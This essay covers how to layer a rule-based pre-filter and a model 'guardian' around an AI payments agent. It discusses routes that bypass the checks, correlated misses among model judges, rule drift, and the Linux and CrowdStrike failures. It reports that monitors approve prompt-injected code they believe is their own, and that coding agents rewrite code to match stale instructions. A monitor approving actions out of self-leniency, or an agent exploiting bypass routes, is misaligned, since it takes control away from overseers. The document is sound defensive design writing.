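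The rocket was destroyed by the failed conversion together with a specification that required a unit to shut down after any software exception. That rule makes sense for a random hardware fault when a healthy spare is available, but not for a design error that both units share. According to Lions, the software detected the error and then handled it badly. A guardian can also mishandle an error it detects. If a malformed account number crashes it, later payments have to wait, and a carelessly written caller may treat the missing answer as approval. The direct-call test should therefore count a crash or a time-out as a failure, even though no money moved.

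### A check that an expert left out

The kernel, the core of an operating system, often copies data into the memory of ordinary programs. Before each copy, it has to check that the address a program supplies belongs to that program. Otherwise the program could make the kernel overwrite kernel memory.

*unsafe_put_user() turns out to be unsafe* (Corbet, 2017) describes how Linux developers tried to save time on this step. Preparing for a copy took longer than the copy itself, so Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, added fast functions that skip the preparations. A developer could then prepare once and make several copies. Before calling the functions, the developer had to check the range of addresses and switch off a hardware protection, then restore the protection afterwards. Torvalds put "unsafe" in the functions' names and explained both preconditions in a comment.

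In 2017 Al Viro, an experienced kernel developer, rewrote waitid, a call that tells one program how another one ended. This was the first use of the fast writing function in the main version of Linux. Viro handled the hardware protection correctly but left out the range check. Cook (2017) reported in *CVE-2017-5123 Linux kernel v4.13 waitid() not calling access_ok()* that a program could then ask for the result to be written to an address inside the kernel, and that an attacker with access to the machine could use this to gain more privileges. Torvalds had looked at the same patch because of another bug and also missed the omission. Developers fixed it in October 2017, early enough that few machines were at risk.

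The bug occurred even though the precondition was written down, the name included a warning, and the caller understood the danger. In *Merge branch 'waitid-fix'*, Torvalds (2017) wrote that he had hoped the name would prevent such bugs, "but no such luck". A sentence in the guardian's documentation might stop the refunds team from making a mistake, but the company shouldn't rely on it.

In a comment below Corbet's article, a reader with the username luto pointed out that the fast functions saved a lot of time by skipping the hardware switch but almost none by skipping the range check, and suggested keeping the check. The guardian's builder can make the same distinction, since avoiding a model call saves 1.5 seconds while leaving out three hard rules saves 0.15 milliseconds.

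Kernel developers considered two remedies. Mark Rutland (2017) proposed "optional paranoid" checks, which would repeat the range check inside similar fast functions on Arm processors to catch callers that had left it out. Torvalds later moved the check into the function that switches off the hardware protection (*make 'user_access_begin()' do 'access_ok()'*, 2019). On processors with that protection, no caller can avoid this function. Torvalds explained that people had been leaving the check out and relying on other operations to imply it, which made it very hard to verify that anyone had done it.

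The following year, someone suggested a variant of the function for callers that had already checked the range. Viro opposed making it public, and Torvalds (2020) called the idea pointless and recommended deleting the early check. The Linux developers therefore settled on one check next to the memory access, where callers could not avoid it, much like a spending limit in the payment code.

### Guardrails tied to a position

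Agent frameworks can create the same gaps. For example, in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version, gives a reasonable explanation for tying guardrails to individual agents: different agents often need different ones.

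A developer who tests one agent at a time can miss this. Suppose the payments company attaches an input guardrail to its payments agent and sends it forbidden requests, all of which the guardrail blocks. Later, the company puts a triage agent in front to sort incoming messages. The payments agent is no longer first in the chain, so its input guardrail stops running, even though its code hasn't changed. The developer needs to test the whole chain as well as the agent alone.

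By default, the JavaScript version runs an input guardrail at the same time as the agent, so the agent may already have used a tool by the time the guardrail flags the input. OpenAI offers a blocking mode that waits for the guardrail to finish before starting the agent, and a company that moves money should use it.

Tool guardrails are closer to the point of use, because they run every time an agent calls the tool they protect. They cover only function tools, which developers define themselves. According to the JavaScript guide, as of March 2026, they do not cover hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. A guardrail on the "send_payment" tool would therefore not check a payment that the agent made by running a shell command to contact the bank. OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every custom tool call to put it next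 to the tool that has the side effect.

Other products set similar boundaries. According to Optimizely's *Assign an input guardrail to a specialized agent*, a guardrail on one agent applies only to messages sent to that agent. More generally, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) found in *guardscope* that a control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it sits.

### Allowing only the pre-filter to call

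A sceptic might reply that if standalone calls are dangerous, the company should make them impossible. It could make the guardian require a password that only the pre-filter has, or set the network to refuse connections to the guardian from anywhere else. The retry job, the refunds service and the month-end script would then have to go through the pre-filter. Passing the hard rules would be a precondition in Meyer's sense, and the company would have only one copy of each rule to maintain.

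Restricting who can call the guardian is often a better repair than repeating the checks. It also blocks callers that nobody has written yet, so a new team that tries to call the guardian directly gets an error on the first day rather than an unchecked payment months later. Calls then have to pass all of the pre-filter's rules, including any that its team adds next year, whereas repeated checks cover only the rules that somebody remembered to copy.

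However, it does not prove that the rules ran. Requests with the forged Next.js header reached the server in the normal way, and the server itself skipped the check. Similarly, the payments company's pre-filter might have an emergency switch that forwards every payment unchecked, and those payments would still reach the guardian from the right machine with the right password.

Restricting access is enough if the following conditions hold:

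- The pre-filter has no setting or code path that forwards a payment without running the hard rules.
- It stops traffic when it can't reach a verdict, and the guardian accepts no other caller during an outage.
- The guardian judges exactly the payment that the pre-filter checked, with no queue or later edit in between.
- The same team controls both stages, or at least has to approve any new caller.

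A guardian inside the pre-filter's own program can meet all four fairly easily, but one that serves several departments or a vendor's customers usually can't.

The company should test the restriction by having the builder try to call the guardian from the machines that run the retry job and the refunds service. Both connections should fail. But the retry job has been using the pre-filter's password since the spring, so the guardian can't tell the two callers apart. Until the company changes that password and gives each program its own, a rule that admits only the pre-filter would also admit the retry job.

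## Estimating how much protection the second check adds

If the company can't close every route around the pre-filter, the guardian's builder needs to know what a copy of the hard rules would be worth. A forbidden payment can get past a rule because the rule never ran on it, or because the rule ran and gave the wrong answer. An identical copy helps only with the skipped check, so the estimate has to keep the two failures apart. It uses three quantities:

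- q, the bypass rate, is the share of forbidden actions that reach the guardian as standalone calls.
- r, the rule error rate, is the share of forbidden actions that the rule wrongly accepts.
- m is the share of forbidden actions that the guardian's model approves.

Suppose that only the pre-filter has the rule. A share q of forbidden actions skips it, and a further share (1 − q)r passes through it because the rule is wrong. The model then approves a share m of both groups, so the share of forbidden actions that gets through is

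[q + (1 − q)r] · m.

If the guardian runs an identical copy of the rule, every forbidden action that reaches the model has been checked against the rule at least once. Running the rule twice gives the same result as running it once, so the share is r · m regardless of route.

If q is 1%, r is 2% and m is 10% (invented values), 0.298% of forbidden actions get through without the copy and 0.2% get through with it. For an agent that proposes 2,000 forbidden payments a day, about six would succeed without the copy and four with it. The copy's contribution is the difference between the two formulas, q(1 − r)m, which grows in proportion to the bypass rate.

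| Forbidden actions that skip the pre-filter (q) | Rule in the pre-filter only | Identical copy in the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.298% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.18% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.2% |

In the bottom row, an attacker has found a standalone route and sends everything through it. The copy cuts the share of forbidden payments that succeed from one in ten to one in 500.

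The builder can't read q off the logs. In one day's logs, 180 of the guardian's 8,180 verdicts (2.2%) were on standalone calls, but q counts only forbidden actions, and a fraudster who learns that the refunds service skips the rules will use that service. A company that worries mainly about careless colleagues can plan for a small q, but one that worries about thieves should look at the bottom row.

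Adding identical copies of the check cannot bring the share below 0.2%, because a fraudster on the approved list gets past all of them. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several layers at once. For example, Ariane 5's backup unit failed on the same conversion as the active one.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out actions that the pre-filter wrongly clears, such as the "get_refund" call, because they never reach the guardian. If the pre-filter wrongly cleared 0.5% of forbidden actions, those alone would exceed the 0.298% above.

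The formula also assumes that the model approves the same share of forbidden actions whatever else has gone wrong. That may be false for standalone calls, because the guardian's prompt includes the claim that the payment "has passed policy checks". Suppose the model approves 30% of forbidden payments that arrive as standalone calls and 10% of the others. The copy then reduces the share that gets through from 0.498% to 0.204%, which is three times the previous reduction.

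The model may also make the same mistakes as the rule. An invoice from a fraudster on the approved list appears to come from a known supplier, which may make the model more likely to approve it. If the model approved half of the payments that the rule wrongly accepts, 1% of forbidden payments would get through even with the copy in place.

### A second rule written differently

The builder could give the guardian a different rule with the same purpose as the pre-filter's, rather than a copy of it. For example, the pre-filter might check whether the payee's name is on the approved list, while the guardian checks whether the company has paid that bank account before. A fraudster who got a name onto the list would probably still fail the guardian's check.

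Suppose the new rule also has an error rate of 2% and the two rules make their mistakes independently. A forbidden payment that goes through the pre-filter has to get past both rules, and a standalone call has to get past only the guardian's. The share that succeeds is

[q · r + (1 − q) · r²] · m,

or about 0.006%, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for an identical copy. Nearly all of that improvement depends on the word "independently".

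Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. They imagined a large population of programmers who could all write software to the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of their programs that would fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

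P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. The squared average is the estimate that assumes independence. The variance is the extra risk that arises because some inputs are harder than others, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other, so each lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, they would both land tails 25% of the time. They do so 26% of the time because they share the condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

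Suppose that 10% of the payments company's forbidden payments are hard to recognise, perhaps because they involve foreign currencies or recently merged suppliers. Each rule misses 20% of those and none of the rest, so its overall error rate is still 2%. Both rules miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard payments, which is 0.4% of all forbidden payments. If the rules' errors were independent across all forbidden payments, that figure would be 0.04%. With the standalone calls and the model included, about 0.042% of forbidden payments get through. This is seven times the overall estimate under independence, but only about a fifth of the figure for an identical copy.

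The gap can be much wider when a designer needs extreme reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the system takes a majority vote. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take 5 programs if they failed independently, but 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also show that adding programs can make a voting system worse if there are inputs that most programs get wrong. Adding checks can't raise the miss rate of a veto system, because one correct refusal is enough. Their difficulty figures were hypothetical, and they called for experiments.

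### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The predicted reliability of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's output, depended on that assumption.

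Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

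The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such inputs if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees, and tested for only one. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

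Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, that 200 tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They expected a stricter process to remove most of the faults, and said their own experiment had produced different results.

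In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults in its programs but had published no test of whether the programs failed independently. Counting faults doesn't settle that question, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also cited a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which again found that failures were not independent. This is one side's account of the dispute, but one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that ran the NASA experiment. Knight and Leveson have the better case on the narrow question of independence.

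They found that redundancy helped a great deal, but far less than theory predicted. Their reply puts the average failure rate at about 700 per million inputs for a single program and 40 per million for three programs that vote. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one per million.

The experiment used students and a single problem, and a spending limit is much simpler than a radar program. Two engineers are unlikely to get the comparison with 5,000 wrong, but both could easily overlook the currency, as in the London office example.

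### Looking for a rule with different blind spots

Two rules are more likely to miss the same cases if the people who write them use the same methods and information. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so in theory two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

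For example, the payee-name rule might miss 20% of one tenth of forbidden payments, while the bank-account rule misses 20% of a different tenth. No payment gets past both rules, and only standalone calls can succeed. The table compares this with the earlier cases.

| Rule in the guardian | 1% of forbidden payments skip the pre-filter | All of them skip it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298% | 10% |
| Identical copy | 0.2% | 0.2% |
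| Different rule, same hard payments | 0.042% | 0.2% |
| Different rule, independent errors | 0.006% | 0.2% |
| Different rule, no hard payments in common | 0.002% | 0.2% |

When every forbidden payment skips the pre-filter, only the guardian's rule runs, so giving the guardian a different rule does no better than giving it a copy of the pre-filter's rule. To get the benefit of both rules on that route, the guardian would have to run both. If the same payments are hard for both rules, 0.04% of forbidden payments would then get through, whether or not they skip the pre-filter.

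To find out which row applies, the company must measure how often both rules miss the same forbidden payment. It needs a sample of forbidden payments that somebody found without using the pre-filter, such as through an audit or a fraud report from the bank. The 2,000 payments that the pre-filter rejected yesterday won't work, because the first rule caught all of them. In a sample of 2,000, each rule should miss about 40 payments. Both should miss about one if their errors are independent, and about eight if the same payments are hard for both.

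A sample of that size can reveal a serious overlap but can't confirm a figure as small as 0.006%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

The cost of writing several versions used to discourage people from doing it. Language models have lowered that cost, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with producing many versions from one specification. The payments company could have a second payee rule within minutes. But if it gives the same policy document to the same model, the second rule may be based on the same misreading of the policy as the first.

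### The price in refused payments

An identical copy of the pre-filter's checks causes no extra false refusals on payments that the pre-filter has just passed, as long as both copies use the same list and limit. When the guardian is called without the pre-filter, the copy may refuse a legitimate payment, but only one that the pre-filter would also have refused.

A different rule will sometimes refuse a legitimate payment that the first one allowed. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of legitimate payments that the two rules refuse. If those mistakes are independent, the pair refuses

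f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

of legitimate payments, where the last term avoids counting a payment twice. If each rule refuses 1%, the pair refuses 1.99%.

Nearly all of the 8,000 payments that the pre-filter refers each day are legitimate, so a new rule that wrongly refuses 1% would stop about 80 of them. If the same payments are hard for both rules, about four forbidden payments a day would succeed with an identical copy of the existing rule, and just under one with the new rule. Delaying about 80 legitimate payments to stop three more forbidden ones may be worthwhile if the forbidden payments are for $48,000 each and a clerk can release a delayed payment in a minute. The identical copy stops about two forbidden payments a day that would otherwise have succeeded, and its false refusals are limited to standalone calls.

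### Whether rules and models miss the same actions

All these estimates multiply by m, which assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the rules' mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested that assumption on 1,119 labelled actions by AI agents, 560 of which should have been blocked. The defences were a layer of 174 pattern-matching rules and four language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and each judge in the table missed 10.5%.

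| Pair | Share both should miss if errors are independent | Share both missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed together about as often as would be expected if their failures were independent, but the two judges failed together almost five times as often as independence would imply. This is good evidence for putting a model behind a rule-based pre-filter, and for using m in the formulas as a first estimate.

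The evidence gives weaker support for relying on the exact product of the two miss rates. Yang found too few joint misses to establish independence formally. On another team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. The tests also included no attackers who adapted to the defences. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, then revise the wording until the model accepts it.

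Yang's earlier paper, *AgentTrust* (2026), suggests why rules and models tend to miss different things. Some dangerous actions contain a string that a rule can look for, such as a command to delete everything on a disk. Other dangerous actions look exactly like harmless ones. For example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief may type the same command to read a stored password.

On 189 unfamiliar cases, hand-written rules gave the right verdict 48.1% of the time, while four model judges were right between 83.6% and 85.2% of the time. Yang then wrote more rules for cloud systems, which raised the rules' accuracy to 56% but didn't help in three categories where the verdict depended mostly on intent. On 630 other cases, some of which had prompted new rules, the rules were right 95.4% of the time. A builder who measures r on the cases that inspired the rules will therefore overestimate how well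 the rules handle new cases.

Accuracy also counts harmless actions, so it can't be used as r. Among the unfamiliar actions that should have been blocked, the rules missed 52.9%. With that value for r, and q and m as before, 5.34% of forbidden actions get through without a repeated check and 5.29% with one. Repeating the check adds almost no protection because the rules are wrong far more often than they are skipped. A spending limit should be much more reliable on the payments it was written for, but the builder of a guardian for a coding agent should take this result seriously.

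Even better rules may add no protection to the pipeline as a whole. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, the extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. The payments company should therefore run the whole pipeline with and without a proposed check, and count how many more forbidden payments it stops with the check.

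Adding a model as another veto can increase false positives too. An early version of AgentTrust used a model to judge every action that the rules hadn't blocked and took the stricter verdict, which raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%.

### A guardian built from the agent's own model

Given the overlap between judges, an invoice that misleads the agent may well mislead the guardian too if a company uses the same model for both.

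Models can also be lenient towards their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models rated actions as safer when they believed the actions were their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection. The effect was strongest when a model reviewed something it had just produced.

If m rose from 10% to 50% in the payments company, 1.49% of forbidden payments would get through without the repeated check and 1% with it. The repeated check would then prevent five times as much harm as it does at 10%.

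Buying the guardian's model from another vendor may avoid some of this leniency, but it won't make the two models' errors independent. Yang found that judges from different vendors missed the same actions about as often as judges from one vendor. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

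n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄],

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of questions φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

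Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, that some inputs are hard for everyone, may account for part of this. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Yang measured it by how other layers performed on the same action, and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to it, depending on the method. The results may differ because people and models find different questions hard.

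Other studies have found the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. A company that upgrades both its agent and its guardian may therefore see fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those that remain may get past both.

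Shared errors limit majority voting in particular. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Giving each model a veto would let one correct model stop a bad payment, but it would also let one mistaken model block a good one.

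The overlap may begin in training. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai then compare seven safety techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one are among the easiest to adopt, and they share almost all of their weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often any technique fails, so it can't supply a value for m. But it gives a reason to expect that two models with similar training will have similar weaknesses, even if different companies made them.

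If a guardian already includes a model, adding rules in code is therefore likely to give more protection than adding a second model. Yang tried both additions on each of the four possible panels of three judges. In total, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the judges had missed, and a fourth judge caught 22. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, the rules' lead shrinks to 31 against 21, and 22 of those 31 catches came from a single panel.

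## Building the repeat so that the two copies agree

Suppose the payments company can't close every route around the pre-filter and decides that its guardian must enforce the three hard rules too. An engineer could paste the rules into the guardian in a few minutes, but the two copies may soon differ. Other designs make both stages use one copy, or let the guardian verify that the pre-filter has already applied the rules.

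### Five designs

The simplest design puts the rules in one function that both stages call:

```
function passes_hard_rules(payment):
    return valid_account(payment.account)
       and payment.payee in approved_list
       and payment.amount_usd <= 5000

pre-filter:  if not passes_hard_rules(payment): refuse
guardian:    if not passes_hard_rules(payment): refuse
```

If both stages call the same function, an engineer only has to change the limit once. But if the pre-filter's team installs a new release on Monday and the guardian's team waits until Friday, the two stages apply different limits for four days. The company can avoid this by keeping the limit and the approved list in one store that both stages read on every call, provided both fail closed when the store doesn't respond. A bug in the function affects both stages, and nothing forces the guardian's programmers to call it.

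A public entry point solves that last problem. Other programs can call only "review", which always runs the rules before the model:

```
public function review(payment):
    if not passes_hard_rules(payment): return REFUSE
    return ask_model(payment)

private function ask_model(payment): ...
```

Linux developers did something similar when they moved the range check into a function that callers couldn't avoid. The design fails if somebody later adds another public function, perhaps for urgent payments, that calls the model directly.

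The rules should also run before the guardian does anything else. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) describes shotgun parsing, in which programmers scatter input checks throughout the code that processes the input. Such a program may act on part of an input before it finds that the rest is invalid. For example, a guardian that set aside $3,200 from the day's budget and then found a malformed account number would have to put the money back.

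A compiler can enforce the order of the steps, as Alexis King (2019) explains in *Parse, don't validate*. If a checking function returns nothing when the check succeeds, a programmer can forget to call it and the program still compiles. King recommends that the function return a value of a new type, which the next step requires:

```
type CheckedPayment        // only check() can create one

function check(payment) -> CheckedPayment or REFUSE
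function ask_model(payment: CheckedPayment) -> verdict
```

King's example is a program that reads a list of folders and checks that it isn't empty. Later code that takes the first folder must handle an empty list again, although the programmer believes the list can never be empty at that point. If somebody removes the early check, the list can be empty, and the compiler gives no warning. If the early check instead returns a list type that can't be empty, the later check becomes unnecessary, and removing the early one stops the program from compiling.

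This guarantee holds only within the program. If the retry job saves a CheckedPayment to a queue or sends it over a network, it becomes ordinary data that another program could have written. The type must also prevent later code from changing the amount.

If the two stages are separate programs, the pre-filter can attach a signed pass to each payment that it has checked:

```
pre-filter, after the rules succeed:
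    pass = sign(private_key,
                fingerprint(payment), rules_version, now + 60 seconds)

guardian:
    refuse unless the signature is valid
              and pass.fingerprint == fingerprint(payment)
              and pass.rules_version == current_version
              and now < pass.expiry
```

The fingerprint is a short value computed from every field of the payment, so changing any field changes the fingerprint. The version number has to cover the approved list as well as the code.

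A plain "already checked" flag, such as the "prechecked" field, doesn't prove who set it, which payment the pre-filter checked or which rules it applied, and it stays set to true after the company changes the limit.

A thief who steals the private key can issue signed passes, and a caller can use a valid pass twice before it expires, so the payment code still needs its invoice reference numbers. The expiry time has to suit the action. The sample code in Next.js's authentication guide signs a visitor's session and lets it last seven days, which is far too long for a payment. The payments company might gain little from a pass, because rerunning its three rules takes 0.15 milliseconds. A pass is more useful when a check is slow, or when the guardian has no access to the approved list.

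Finally, the guardian's team could write its own version of the same rules. This protects against a coding mistake in one version, such as writing "less than" where the policy means "at most". The two versions should always agree, unlike the payee-name and bank-account rules, which check different facts.

A company that asks a coding agent to write the second copy should not give it access to the first, because the agent may copy its flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks from real C and C++ projects. They tested each task in two versions of the project, one where similar existing code was more secure and one where it was less secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the less secure version. When asked to explain their vulnerable code, agents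 said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. When asked to review the same code for bugs, they found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Instructions to be careful reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

| Design | Protects against | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared function | An edit to only one copy | The stages run different releases, or the guardian never calls it |
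| Public entry point | Callers that skip the rules | Another function gives access to the model |
| Checked type | Programmers who forget the check | The payment leaves the program |
| Signed pass | False, altered or outdated claims that the check ran | Somebody steals the key, or the pre-filter's rules are wrong |
| Second implementation | A coding mistake in one version | The versions drift apart, or share a mistake |

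The company can combine these designs. For three rules that take little compute, a shared function inside a public entry point is probably enough, with the limit and the approved list kept in one store.

### A lower limit in only one copy

Drift occurs when two copies of a rule that were meant to agree grow different. Suppose the company lowers its limit from $5,000 to $2,000 after a fraud, but an engineer updates only one copy. The agent then proposes paying the paper supplier $3,200, which the new policy forbids.

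| Copy that still has the $5,000 limit | Payment goes through the pre-filter | Payment goes straight to the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian's | Pre-filter refuses it | Guardian's rule accepts it and the model decides |
| Pre-filter's | Pre-filter accepts it, then guardian's rule refuses it | Guardian's rule refuses it |

The payment can go out in only one of the four cases, but that case is a standalone call, which the repeated check was supposed to cover. The error is also hard to notice because the pre-filter correctly blocks such payments on the normal route. The model may not catch the payment if its prompt still gives the limit as $5,000.

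A company that lowers a limit should update the guardian first. If the pre-filter is still outdated, the guardian refuses the forbidden payments that the pre-filter passes, and these refusals soon reveal the problem in the guardian's logs. When a limit rises, as in the $8,000 example, suppliers' complaints reveal an outdated copy, but nobody is likely to complain about a payment that an outdated rule allowed.

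### How often copies drift

In *Do Code Clones Matter?* (2009), Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues measured how often duplicated code drifts in practice. They searched five working systems, four of them commercial, for groups of similar passages and showed the differences to the systems' developers.

| Result | Groups |
|---|---|
| Similar passages found | 1,427 |
| Passages in the group differed | 724 |
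| Developers had not intended the difference | 203 |
| The unintended difference was a fault | 107 |

Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the system or lose data. Most of the differences were deliberate, but about half of the accidental ones were faults. In the oldest system, written in Cobol, only 10% of the differences that developers rated were accidental. Copying was so common in that system that its maintainers routinely searched for duplicates before changing anything.

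The five systems were not a random sample, and other researchers have reached different conclusions about how much duplication matters. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) cites Rahman, Bird and Devanbu, who found that most bugs had no significant association with duplicated code. The 2016 paper also examined three more systems and found faults in 17% of the duplicates that differed. These results are compatible, since duplicates can diverge dangerously even if most bugs arise elsewhere.

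The search tool that Juergens and colleagues used would probably have missed the payments company's problem. It looked for passages of at least ten statements and ignored differences in constants, so it would have treated limits of $5,000 and $2,000 as the same.

Some duplication is sensible. In *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, Kapser and Godfrey (2008) judged that as many as 71% of the duplicates they examined in two open-source programs made the software easier to maintain. They note that financial institutions often copy code deliberately, because an error can cost far more than maintaining a second copy. A team can then change one copy without risking a failure in the systems that use the other. In *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!*, Godfrey and Kapser (2021) recommend that, before removing a duplicate, developers consider why it was made, what risk it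 is likely to pose and how that risk could be reduced.

Kapser and Godfrey distinguish copies that developers expect to evolve independently from copies that must change together because they meet the same requirement. If the company plans to give refunds their own limit, a separate refund rule makes sense. But the limit on ordinary payments is one requirement, so both copies must change whenever it does.

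### Copies written by coding agents

Coding agents may create duplicates that nobody planned. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 617 proposed changes to one popular project. For each change, they compared every new function with the project's existing functions and recorded the closest match as a redundancy score. Agents' changes averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153. Across a larger set of projects, reviewers' comments were no more negative about agents' work than about people's. Huang and colleagues infer that reviewers overlook the duplication, though the tone of a comment is weak evidence of what a reviewer noticed. A high score shows only that two functions are similar, and results may differ in other projects.

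Duplication doesn't necessarily create more maintenance work in the short term. Kraishan (*Not All Agents Are Equal*, 2026) followed merged changes by five coding agents for 90 days. None of the agents' code needed measurably more follow-up work per line than people's code, although developers reversed changes by one agent, Devin, more often. The study didn't measure duplication, and the changes dated from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may perform differently. A second copy of a spending limit causes no trouble until somebody changes the limit, which may not happen within 90 days.

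A limit can also have copies outside the code. Many projects contain a file of written instructions for coding agents, and *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what two agents did when that file no longer matched the code. Claude Code followed the code in 7.5% of its choices and Codex CLI in 0.8%. Adding one sentence that told them to follow the code raised those figures to 94.4% and 88.3%. Without that sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20. If the payments company's instruction file still gives the limit as $5,000, an agent working on something else might change the code back to that limit.

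### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In July 2024, a mismatch between two parts of CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, crashed Windows computers (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024). Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel and compares activity on the computer with patterns that suggest an attack. CrowdStrike distributes new patterns in channel files. A Content Validator checks each file before release, and a Content Interpreter on the customer's computer applies the patterns.

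In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange data. The type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's tests didn't reveal the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The first patterns it released also used a wildcard there, so the code never needed the missing value.

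On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new version of Channel File 291 with a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st field. The validator checked the file against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and accepted it. The interpreter then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It had no bounds check to compare the item's position with the list's length, so it read memory past the end of the list, treated the contents as an address and crashed the computer.

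Repeating the validator's check inside the interpreter wouldn't have prevented the crash. An exact copy would have used the same definition, expected 21 inputs and accepted the same file. The interpreter needed to check the list it had received.

CrowdStrike made or planned changes at every stage:

| Stage | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Building the software | Check that each pattern type supplies the right number of inputs | In use from 27 July |
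| Code that supplies the values | Supply 21 values instead of 20 | Update due by 9 August |
| Interpreter | Check bounds, and check that the list has the expected length | Written on 25 July, update due by 9 August |
| Validator | Allow only a wildcard in the 21st field | In place by 6 August |
| Validator | Reject patterns that need more fields than the interpreter receives | Due by 19 August |
| Testing | Test every field with something other than a wildcard, and test every new pattern | In place by 6 August |
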